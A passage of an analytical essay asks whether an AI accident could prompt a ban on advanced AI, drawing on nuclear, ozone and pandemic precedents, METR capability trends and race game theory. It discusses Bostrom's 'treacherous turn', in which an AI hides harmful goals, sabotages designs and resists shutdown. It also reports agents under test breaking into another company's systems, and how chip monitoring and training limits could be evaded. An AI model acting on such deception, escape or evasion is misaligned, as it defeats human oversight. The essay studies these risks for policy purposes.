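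How much of the slowdown was due to Chernobyl is harder to say, and *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) could find only a handful of econometric studies of such questions. A more recent attempt comes from Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper that covers 34 countries. Their basic equation is

y = β × PostChernobyl + γ,

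where y is the number of operating reactors a country gains in a year, PostChernobyl equals 1 after the accident and 0 before it, and γ is a constant for each country that allows for permanent differences between them. (The full equation also includes control variables and an error term.) β is then the average change after the accident. They estimate it at −0.3, meaning that the average country gained 0.3 fewer reactors a year, or at −0.6 to −0.7 when they allow for income or for each country's own trend. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, the drop was between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors a year. In the others it was between nothing and 0.3.

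β captures everything that changed after 1986, however, and not only Chernobyl. Every government heard about the accident, so there is no unaffected group of countries to compare with. Counting operating reactors also gives a poor idea of when people made decisions, because reactors take years to build. Makarin and colleagues write that the number of American reactors completely stopped growing after Chernobyl, but in the official figures it rose from 96 in 1985 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished old projects. Growth then ended because nobody had ordered a reactor since 1978.

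*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier abstract of the research, attributes the drop to longer construction delays in democracies. This seems a better explanation for a sudden drop, because an accident can delay a half-built reactor at once, while a fall in orders takes years to affect the number of operating reactors.

### Who made use of Chernobyl

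Makarin and colleagues also ask whether fossil-fuel interests "leverage[d]" Chernobyl against a competitor, which makes their paper the closest thing to a study of accident leveraging in practice. They matched political donations to votes in the US Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more fossil-fuel money were no less likely than other members to vote for nuclear power. Afterward they were less likely to, and the change was largest on close votes. Donations from the fossil-fuel industry also increased.

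American newspapers with more fossil-fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than other papers. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They did not speak more than others about other public safety issues, so a general concern for safety probably does not explain the change.

None of this proves that the money changed the votes, since companies may have given more to politicians who were already changing their minds. But it suggests that Chernobyl had such a large effect partly because a rich, well-organised industry was ready to use it. It is hard to name an industry that would gain as much from a ban on more powerful AI.

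The slowdown also harmed people's health, because places with fewer reactors burned more fossil fuel and had dirtier air. Makarin and colleagues estimate that this led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide since 1986, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain. They warn against taking the global figure literally, and they could not put a value on the meltdowns that building fewer reactors may have prevented. The American figure probably greatly overstates Chernobyl's effect, because US reactor orders had stopped seven years earlier.

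The effect on safety was also mixed. Utilities had few new reactors to replace old ones, so they kept the old ones running past their planned retirement. Makarin and colleagues find that such reactors have more accidents. A restriction meant to reduce a danger can increase it if people keep using the older version of the technology.

### Fukushima and the bans that governments are undoing

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people in Japan and cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. This accident led to more bans than the other two. Japan itself shut down its reactors and ran none from September 2013 until August 2015, when it began to restart them.

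Germany had planned to leave nuclear power since the early 2000s, and had postponed its exit only months before Fukushima. After the accident it closed eight of its 17 reactors and returned to an early exit. Fukushima revived a ban that already had a strong movement behind it. The last three reactors shut down in April 2023, according to the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet (*Olaszország visszatér az atomenergiához, Svájc üzemidőt hosszabbít*, 2026). Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), cited by Makarin and colleagues, estimate the social cost of Germany's post-Fukushima closures at three to eight billion euros a year, mostly because of air pollution.

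After the Fukushima accident, the Swiss government began phasing out nuclear power, and 58% of voters approved a law in 2017 that banned new plants but let existing ones run. Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants* explains that by 2026, worries about blackouts and climate targets increasingly outweighed the fears left by Fukushima. The war in Ukraine had made imported gas look risky, and electric cars and heating were expected to need much more power. Both houses of parliament voted to lift the ban, the second in June 2026. *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants* (Dönmez, 2026) reports that the Green Party planned to force a referendum on the change.

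Other governments were also moving back toward nuclear power. In May 2026 Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, launched a plan to bring it back after almost four decades, though the bill still had to pass both houses of parliament. In November 2026 a majority of Taiwanese voters chose to abandon the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, as nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy* (2026) reports. Taiwan had shut down its last reactor the year before.

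Cappelen and colleagues admit that none of their precedents has shaped a technology for a thousand years, but none of these technologies is anywhere near that old. It is more worrying that several nuclear bans were seriously challenged within one or two generations, and in Switzerland within a decade. The accidents were no less serious by then, but people wanted electricity more, and Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to create the same kind of temptation.

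However, lifting a ban doesn't immediately bring an industry back. In *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again*, Michel (2026) found that the country's large power companies did not want to build new plants. One of them, Axpo, said the financial risk would be bearable only if the state took on most of it, and Michel thinks a new plant is unlikely to operate before 2045. The delay after a ban on AI would probably be shorter. Reactors need sites, suppliers and decades of investment, but anyone who had kept a copy of an AI model and enough chips could start running it again the day the ban ended.

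### Airships

The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras. Passenger airships never recovered, so Cappelen and colleagues have some reason to say that the disaster ended the technology. But no international ban followed. Germany flew a sister ship until 1939, and the US Navy kept using smaller airships until 1962.

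The Hindenburg disaster hastened the end of a technology that was already losing to aeroplanes. It was also the last of several airship disasters. Britain had given up its own airship programme after the R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people, and the crash of the American airship Akron killed 73 in 1933. Aeroplanes, meanwhile, were improving, and in 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat, which was faster than travelling by airship.

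### The ozone hole

The strongest precedent for a lasting ban is the one on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, which Cappelen and colleagues don't mention. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within a few years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

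The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments turned this into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996 and in poorer ones in 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The treaty has also survived a serious case of cheating. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

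The ozone hole is an imperfect precedent for accident leveraging because it was closer to a discovery that a predicted danger was real than to an ordinary accident. Nobody saw it happen, and it had no identifiable victims. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, so uncertainty about the cause need not prevent a strong response.

Other conditions were unusually favourable. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Companies could make and sell substitutes. Consumers still had refrigerators and hardly noticed that the gas inside had changed.

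### Covid-19 and research on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. Some of it is harmless, but some might make a virus more dangerous to people. Evans and Muldoon (2021) give the example of a strain of the MERS coronavirus that scientists altered to infect mice, which made the human disease easier to study. Supporters of a ban on the dangerous experiments have to separate them from many useful ones, much as supporters of a ban on AI have to separate dangerous systems from the rest.

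The US has twice tightened its policy on gain-of-function research after an alarm. In 2014, after mishaps with anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox samples in government laboratories, it paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The mishaps killed nobody, so this is a case of near-accidents leading to a moratorium. The moratorium lasted three years and applied only to federally funded research. Scientists had been arguing about bird flu experiments since 2011, so the idea of a pause was familiar before the alarm.

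Covid-19 killed millions of people, but for several years it led to less restriction of technology. Two posts from 2022 drew opposite conclusions from this about AI. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that Covid is the wrong comparison because people generally regard a pandemic as a natural event. A nuclear accident gives the public an industry to blame, and so would a disaster caused by a large technology company. The post predicts something close to a shutdown of AI research if the media could blame such a company's AI laboratory for millions of deaths. It expects the response to be forceful, though many of the measures would be foolish, as they were after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

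The post relies heavily on the Three Mile Island accident, which it says made new American reactors uneconomic. Reactor orders had already collapsed before the 1979 accident, which weakens that example considerably. One reader of the post pointed out that a country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil by regulating its own reactors, whereas its protection from pandemics depends on what other countries do. AI resembles pandemics in this respect. Another reader noted that restrictions on nuclear power had largely spared its military uses, and feared that after an AI accident the public might lose access to powerful chips while AI companies carried on.

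Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). Early in 2021 he had urged people in the effective altruism movement to treat biological risk as a practice run for AI. He argued that if they could not get gain-of-function research banned after a pandemic that had cost trillions of dollars, they had no hope of getting governments to coordinate on AI. He thought the virus research should be easier to ban, because few people wanted it and much of its funding was public, while AI had enormous commercial interests behind it and the argument that it was dangerous was more abstract. Soares judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" by October 2022.

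He considered two replies. The first was that AI might need only modest help from governments, which he found hard to believe. The second was that campaigners had been too new to have much influence, and that in 20 years their allies would hold senior posts. He had some sympathy with the second reply, but doubted that sensible advisers make much difference.

Several readers thought Soares was drawing too strong a conclusion from one example. Governments had acted with some success on the Y2K computer bug, on securing Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War and on tracking asteroids. A reader with policy experience said that campaigners normally expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform, so less than two years was a short test. A defender of Soares answered that AI was harder than anything governments had managed before, so their ordinary successes gave little reassurance.

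One reader asked him whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within the next year would change his mind. They took longer than that, until May 2025, when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. He also ordered an end to funding for such work in China and other countries of concern. His administration blamed Covid on a laboratory leak, which fits the LessWrong post's view that people restrict a technology when they can blame someone for it.

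"Approximately nothing" is no longer true after the order, but this helps Soares's opponents only a little, because the order came five years after the pandemic began, covers only one country's public money, and could be cancelled by a later president. The international response didn't include a ban either. In May 2025, World Health Organization members adopted the pandemic agreement whose early stages Cappelen and colleagues mention. It deals mostly with preparing for outbreaks and sharing vaccines.

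### Deaths without a ban, and a shock that sped things up

Deaths from cars and air pollution have not led governments to ban the machines responsible, partly because the deaths come steadily and in many places at once, and because people depend on those machines. Governments have instead removed particular causes of harm. After a smog killed thousands of Londoners in December 1952, Britain passed a law in 1956 that restricted smoky fuels in some areas. Countries banned leaded petrol one by one, the last in 2021, and people kept driving. If an AI accident had a fixable cause, governments could easily fix that cause instead of banning AI development.

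A shock can also make a government want more of a technology. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed no one, but it alarmed Americans because a rival had got ahead of them and a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead. Within a year the United States had founded the space agency NASA and the military research agency ARPA, and had increased funding for science education. If people took an AI incident mainly as evidence of how capable another country's systems had become, they might likewise want more AI development.

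### Technologies that nobody built

All these cases started with a disaster or a shock, and a list of famous disasters probably makes restraint look rarer than it is. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but weapons that were planned and never built get little attention. Other abandoned projects may have left no public record. Even when a record exists, historians can easily misread it by assuming that a state gave up a technology because it would never have worked.

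States have abandoned weapons projects more often than one might expect. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States never built it. States have given up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they pursued or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Some of these decisions had more to do with cost or bureaucratic rivalry than with danger, but others reflected public pressure, a treaty or concern about risk.

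These examples should make people somewhat more hopeful about an AI ban in general. They give less support to using an accident to win one, because most of them didn't require an accident. They also tended to involve technologies that one institution controlled, that took a long time to develop and that earned nothing until finished. AI differs in each respect, since many companies develop it and each new version can be sold.

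The choice of examples can also create a bias in the other direction. Anyone looking for accidents that changed policy will start with Chernobyl and the Hindenburg, and will tend to overlook industrial accidents that led only to an inquiry. A fair estimate of how often accidents lead to bans would need a list of accidents chosen without regard to what happened afterwards.

### What separates the bans from the rest

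| Event | Response | Countries | How long it lasted | What else pushed the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Stricter rules | United States | No new orders for decades | Weak demand, costly financing, coal and gas |
| Chernobyl | Stricter rules; a few phase-outs | Rules in many countries | Italy planned a return in 2026 | Fossil-fuel lobbying; earlier fall in orders |
| Fukushima | Phase-outs; long shutdown in Japan | A few | Swiss parliament voted to lift its ban in 2026 | Existing anti-nuclear movements |
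| Hindenburg | Loss of passengers, no general ban | Not applicable | Permanent so far | Earlier crashes; better aeroplanes |
| Ozone hole | Cuts, then a ban on CFCs | All UN members | Still in force | Substitutes; support from DuPont |
| Laboratory mishaps of 2014 | Pause in public funding | United States | Three years | Dispute over bird flu experiments |
| Covid-19 | Pause in public funding | United States | Began in 2025 | Belief in a laboratory leak |

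Restrictions lasted while there was a good enough alternative to the restricted technology, and came under pressure when there was not. In the ozone case, there was a cheap way to do without the banned product. Airship passengers had aeroplanes, and countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas, at least until gas became expensive and climate targets became strict. The number of deaths does not explain the differences. The ozone hole led to the only worldwide ban in the table, although nobody could point to a person it had killed, while Covid-19 led to a pause in one country's funding.

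Whether AI has such an alternative depends on what a ban covers. A ban on all machine learning would take away services people already use and leave nothing comparable to replace them. If a ban covered only systems more powerful than today's, existing systems would be the alternative, and people would give up only benefits they had not yet experienced. That is a smaller sacrifice than the Swiss or the Germans made, and it is probably the best historical argument for an early ban that leaves current systems alone.

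The Montreal Protocol also worked because a country gained little from breaking it. A manufacturer that cheated by using old refrigerants saved a little money, but its government gained no power over other countries. The national nuclear bans did not need other countries to cooperate, since Switzerland could close its reactors whatever France did with its own. A ban on powerful AI would need nearly every country to join, as the Montreal Protocol did, but a state that secretly broke it might hope to gain a military or economic lead over the others.

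## Whether a warning would come in time

Governments could still act after Chernobyl and the discovery of the ozone hole, because neither event took away their power to close reactors or ban ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI disaster might take away their power to stop AI, and there might be no smaller disaster before it. Sterri and Skjelbred consider this the biggest problem with accident leveraging. Campaigners could not use what they had prepared if the first serious accident left governments unable to act.

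### No fire alarm

Sterri and Skjelbred draw partly on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's (2017) *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 psychology experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

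Yudkowsky's explanation is that people in a group try to look calm while they check how the others are reacting, and so they see only other people looking calm. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argues that nothing will play this role for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is close. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, researchers learned mostly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it badly. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced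 one.

Yudkowsky's essay is about signs that AGI is near, however, not about accidents. Nobody could miss a disaster that killed thousands of people, and one reader of the essay suggested that an "AI Chernobyl" might be the missing alarm. Part of the problem Yudkowsky describes would remain, because people could all agree that an AI system had caused the disaster and still disagree about whether much more dangerous systems were two years away or forty. Anyone who thought they were forty years away would have a reason to put off an expensive ban.

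Yudkowsky also doubts that a shock makes incompetent institutions competent. Under what he calls the law of continued failure, a country careless enough to use a nine-digit number as the password to everyone's bank account won't fix the system after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. Governments that had allowed CFCs for decades did eventually ban them, so the law is too strong as a general rule. But it is a reasonable warning against expecting officials who have never thought about AI risk to think well about it in the week after a disaster. Another reader of the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Officials could likewise agree beforehand on how they would respond to a particular kind of AI accident.

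### The treacherous turn

Yudkowsky expects people to argue about the warning signs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how there might be none in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed.

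A system with harmful goals would have good reasons to wait before acting on them. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that while the system is weak, its operators can shut it down or change its goals, and it can get more by trading with others than by fighting them. Those reasons disappear once it can take what it wants and resist being shut down.

The turn can happen without any plan to deceive. In another of Bostrom's examples, developers give an AI system the goal of making its sponsor happy. For years the best way to do that is to be helpful. Then the system becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier good behaviour was real, so no test of its honesty would have revealed the danger.

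In Bostrom's story, a driverless truck crashes and a military drone kills civilians. Some people demand regulation, while others demand smarter systems that make fewer mistakes. Engineers build the smarter systems and accidents become rarer, so people conclude that more intelligence makes AI safer, which is true only of weak systems. By the time strong systems arrive, those who warned of disaster have a record of false alarms. If Bostrom is right, early accidents could reduce the chance of a ban.

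One reply is that a system with harmful goals may be unable to wait, because its developers might change its values first. Bostrom answers that in some cases a system might not mind being replaced, if it expected its successor to have similar goals. It might also malfunction on purpose in a way that gave engineers false confidence in the next design. But this requires a system that is excellent at strategy before it is powerful in other ways, and engineers who never catch it planning.

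### Accidents caused by weaker systems

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept that AI may cause disasters before it causes human extinction. But they argue that a superintelligent system would not make a mistake that let people shut it down, so any disaster people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People might then guard against that weaker system and continue towards superintelligence. In their example of a bioweapon attack, the developer could claim that its model had been too stupid to notice the terrorist's tricks and that the solution was a smarter model.

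They also doubt that danger grows smoothly with ability. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth of the damage a superintelligence could. Early escape attempts may be feeble enough to ignore, and each later attempt isn't newsworthy because it is only slightly better than one people have already heard about.

As an important exception, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that politicians might use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided that enough of them already wanted to. They compare this to the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and used them as an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares thereby concede much of what accident leveraging needs, because the accident doesn't have to prove that superintelligence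 would be deadly if people in government already believe it and need only an occasion to act.

There are reasons to expect at least some visible trouble first. AI companies need investors, and Sterri and Skjelbred argue that investors will keep paying only if the companies release profitable products along the way. They conclude that job losses would come before extinction. Accidents may come before it too, because products used by millions of people have many chances to go wrong.

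Released products may lag behind the most dangerous systems, though. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the data included test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. So an accident with a released product could involve a system its developer had already surpassed.

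Gradual progress can also end in a sudden jump. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI system that needs three abilities to match people. Researchers develop them one at a time and keep improving the ones they already have. When the last ability reaches human level, the other two are probably far beyond it. Earlier versions might cause accidents, but those failures would be a poor guide to the complete system.

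The incidents of 2026 partly support the gradual view. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Evidently, AI systems far too weak to overpower humanity can still do serious and visible wrong. The incident also makes part of what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 out of date. They attributed the public's indifference partly to the fact that AI systems had so far tried to escape only in contrived laboratory tests.

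But no number of such incidents could rule out a treacherous turn, because a system that successfully hid its aims would not appear in the record. The incidents make it much less likely that humanity will get no warning at all, though they are little evidence of whether the system that matters most would give one.

### Points of no return

A warning is useful only while governments can still act on it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could take that ability away. He works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, and the institute wants AI development halted, but his question also matters to governments that only want to keep the option of halting it.

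Barnett assumes that a ban would work by limiting training, the stage at which developers create a model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Governments would move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, forbid training runs above a certain size, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models. Barnett identifies 15 developments that would undermine this plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

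| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need much less computing power; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI systems that can survive and spread without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research; dependence on AI and public support for it; a more divided world |
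| Reversible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

An accident could help most with the last row, because three of its four items depend mainly on what people are willing to do. A frightened public might turn against the companies, and frightened governments might accept inspectors. But researchers would still know the algorithms, and a model that thousands of people had downloaded could not be recalled.

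The spread of hardware is the slowest of these problems to develop. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. But chips are reaching more countries through smuggling and ordinary sales. Even if most chips remained easy to find, the rest might be enough for a secret training run.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, which makes hidden chips more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year. If the reduction continued until one consumer chip could train a dangerous model, limits on training would be hopeless.

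Creating a dangerous model may itself be a point of no return. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that deleted such a model could not prove to other states that no copy remained. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, give substantial help in building another model that could, or be modified to do either.

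His definition creates a serious difficulty for accident leveraging. If a model causes an accident alarming enough to justify a ban, it may already be one of the models that governments needed to prevent. They would then have to control every small group of chips that could run it. Near-accidents have the same problem, since the model still exists afterwards. The most useful accident would come from a model dangerous enough to frighten people but not so dangerous that governments would have to find every copy, and there may be few such models.

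Cappelen and colleagues describe a different point of no return, the growing dependence on AI that makes each new advance harder to refuse. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult, but not almost impossible, to reverse. He adds that investors are already building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, so a ban would cost them money even if it left every existing service running. Waiting for AI to spread would make a useful accident more likely, since a system that runs hospitals and power grids can cause a more convincing accident than a chatbot can, but it would also make a ban more difficult, because such a system is much harder to give up.

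Some of Barnett's 15 developments would make a ban more expensive or intrusive, but not impossible. They matter less to governments willing to accept a weaker guarantee of safety. Nobody knows where the thresholds are, and he warns that people may recognise one only after passing it.

### How far AI could advance while a law is being made

Even a government that decided on a ban the day after an accident would need time to write the law, pass it and bring it into force. Emergency powers might be faster, but suppose the process takes 18 months.

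METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It records how long people take to do each task, and then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. If this length doubles every D months, then over a delay of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D).

If the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every 4 months, and a law applies 18 months after an accident, that length grows by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23, during the delay. If the best systems could do one-hour tasks when the accident happened, their successors could do tasks of nearly three working days before the law applied.

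Estimates of the doubling time have been fairly close to this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's original chart. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 131 days for models released since 2023. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an early 2026 LessWrong post, describes growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The table shows what each rate would mean for different delays.

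| Growth in task length | Doubling time | 6-month delay | 18-month delay | 36-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 3 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Original METR chart | 4 months | 3 times | 23 times | 512 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 3 times | 18 times | 330 times |
| Threefold a year | 7.6 months | 2 times | 5 times | 27 times |

The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a four-month doubling time were off by up to 10%, task lengths would grow between 17-fold and 32-fold over 18 months.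 METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

A 23-fold growth does not mean that systems become 23 times as capable or dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

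The tasks are also tidier than most work. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that AI systems kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer but were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful.

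In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with records of real work inside AI companies. He finds that AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. If real work were improving at the same rate as the tests, it would lag them by less than two years, since a factor of 41 is between five and six doublings at four months each. But Naam argues that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the forecasts. If he is right, lawmakers have more time than the table suggests.

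A warning would leave less time to act if AI speeds up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's report on Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence before publication, so outsiders cannot check the figure. If a similar acceleration halved the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete to two months, that length would grow 512-fold in 18 months.

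METR's estimate also raises doubts about Barnett's plan to leave existing models running. He assumes that they aren't catastrophically dangerous, but he defines that term to include models that substantially help build dangerous ones. If Anthropic's models already account for most of a doubling in its speed of progress, they may be close to meeting that definition.

The fall in the computing power needed for training is more directly relevant than task length, which has no known relation to a point of no return. The computing power needed determines how many chips an inspector has to find. If it fell 3-fold a year, a training run that needed 10,000 chips at the time of the accident would need about 1,900 when the law took effect 18 months later, assuming the run took equally long. If it fell 60-fold a year, the run would need about 22. Inspectors could probably find 1,900 chips in one place,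 but 22 would be easy to hide.

### How early the accident has to be

For accident leveraging to work, a convincing accident has to happen early enough for a ban to take effect before the point of no return. It also can't happen before AI systems are able to cause a convincing accident. If C is the date when they first can, L is the delay before a ban takes effect and R is the point of no return, then the accident has to fall between

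C and R − L.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems become able to cause a convincing accident in 24 months and that the point of no return is 48 months away. If a ban takes 18 months, the accident has to happen between months 24 and 30, a six-month window. If preparation cuts the time needed for a ban to 6 months, the window lasts until month 42 and is three times as long. If the point of no return is only 40 months away and a ban takes 18 months, there is no window, because the accident would have to happen by month 22, before AI systems could cause one.

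In Cappelen and colleagues' story of the safety device that saves a city, the AI system that threatens the city appears in 2030, and one able to destroy humanity appears in 2040. Ten years would be ample time to pass a law. If the gap were only one or two years, the result would depend almost entirely on what governments had already prepared.

Campaigners cannot choose when an accident happens, but they can shorten the delay between an accident and a ban by drafting a law in advance. Governments can also postpone the point of no return. Barnett recommends that they track chips, limit exports of chipmaking equipment, pay for research on monitoring, and require AI companies to report what their systems can do. These measures would cost little compared with a ban, and governments could begin them without waiting for an accident.

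## Whether rival states would stop after an accident

Even if an accident comes early enough and persuades a government that AI is too dangerous, that government still has to consider what its rivals will do. If it stops and they carry on, it faces the same danger and also loses the race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when an accident would change these incentives.

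### A game between two states

In this example with invented numbers, two states can each race towards superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other loses 5. If both race, each gets 2. If at least one state races, there is also a 20% chance of a disaster that reduces each state's payoff by C, an average loss of 0.2C. The table shows one state's payoffs.

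| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −5 − 0.2C |
| Race | 10 − 0.2C | 2 − 0.2C |

If the rival stops, the state does better by racing as long as C is below 50. If the rival races, the state does better by 7 if it races too, however large C is, because its risk of disaster is the same either way.

When C is below 10, both states would rather race together than stop together. Between 10 and 50, they would rather stop together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Above 50 it becomes a stag hunt, in which each state does best by doing the same as its rival. An accident that raises both states' estimate of C from 30 to 100 therefore makes an agreement possible, but each state still needs to believe that the other will keep it.

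How much trust they need depends on C. If a state thinks there is a chance p that its rival will stop, stopping is the better choice when

p × (0.2C − 10) > (1 − p) × 7.

If C is 60, the state has to be at least 78% sure that its rival will stop. It needs to be 41% sure if C is 100, and 19% sure if C is 200. So even after C has passed 50, a more frightening accident keeps lowering the certainty the state needs. If the loser of the race lost 20 instead of 5, the state would need to be 69% sure at a C of 100, rather than 41%.

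### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Several published models have the same two cases. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. Each country chooses between cautious and accelerated development. The first to develop AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either has accelerated. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival has a chance x, below one half, of being first. Accelerating is best whatever the rival does if

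(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Mutual caution becomes stable if c is larger than the left-hand side. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, c has to exceed 2.4. But caution in this model still ends in AGI, so the condition shows when rivals might slow down, not when they would accept a ban.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each one. If a country breaks an agreement, its rival can punish it by racing from then on. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely in any given round, because a country that expects to win soon has little to fear from later retaliation. It also works best when both countries gain more before AGI arrives if both are cautious than if both race. An accident would therefore help more while AGI still seemed distant.

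*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, expresses the threshold as a probability. The post answers a writer named Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that stopped could not retaliate. Ash concluded that stopping makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. According to the post's algebra, if disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster exceeds

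1 / (1 + k).

A state would have reason to stop if it thought the chance of disaster was above a threshold that depends on k, the number of times worse disaster would be than winning would be good. The threshold is 50% if k is 1, 10% if k is 9, and 1% if k is 99. An accident could help by raising either the estimated chance of disaster or k. But k depends on who is deciding. One reader pointed out that a leader who expected superintelligence to prevent their own death from ageing might value winning very highly, which would lower k.

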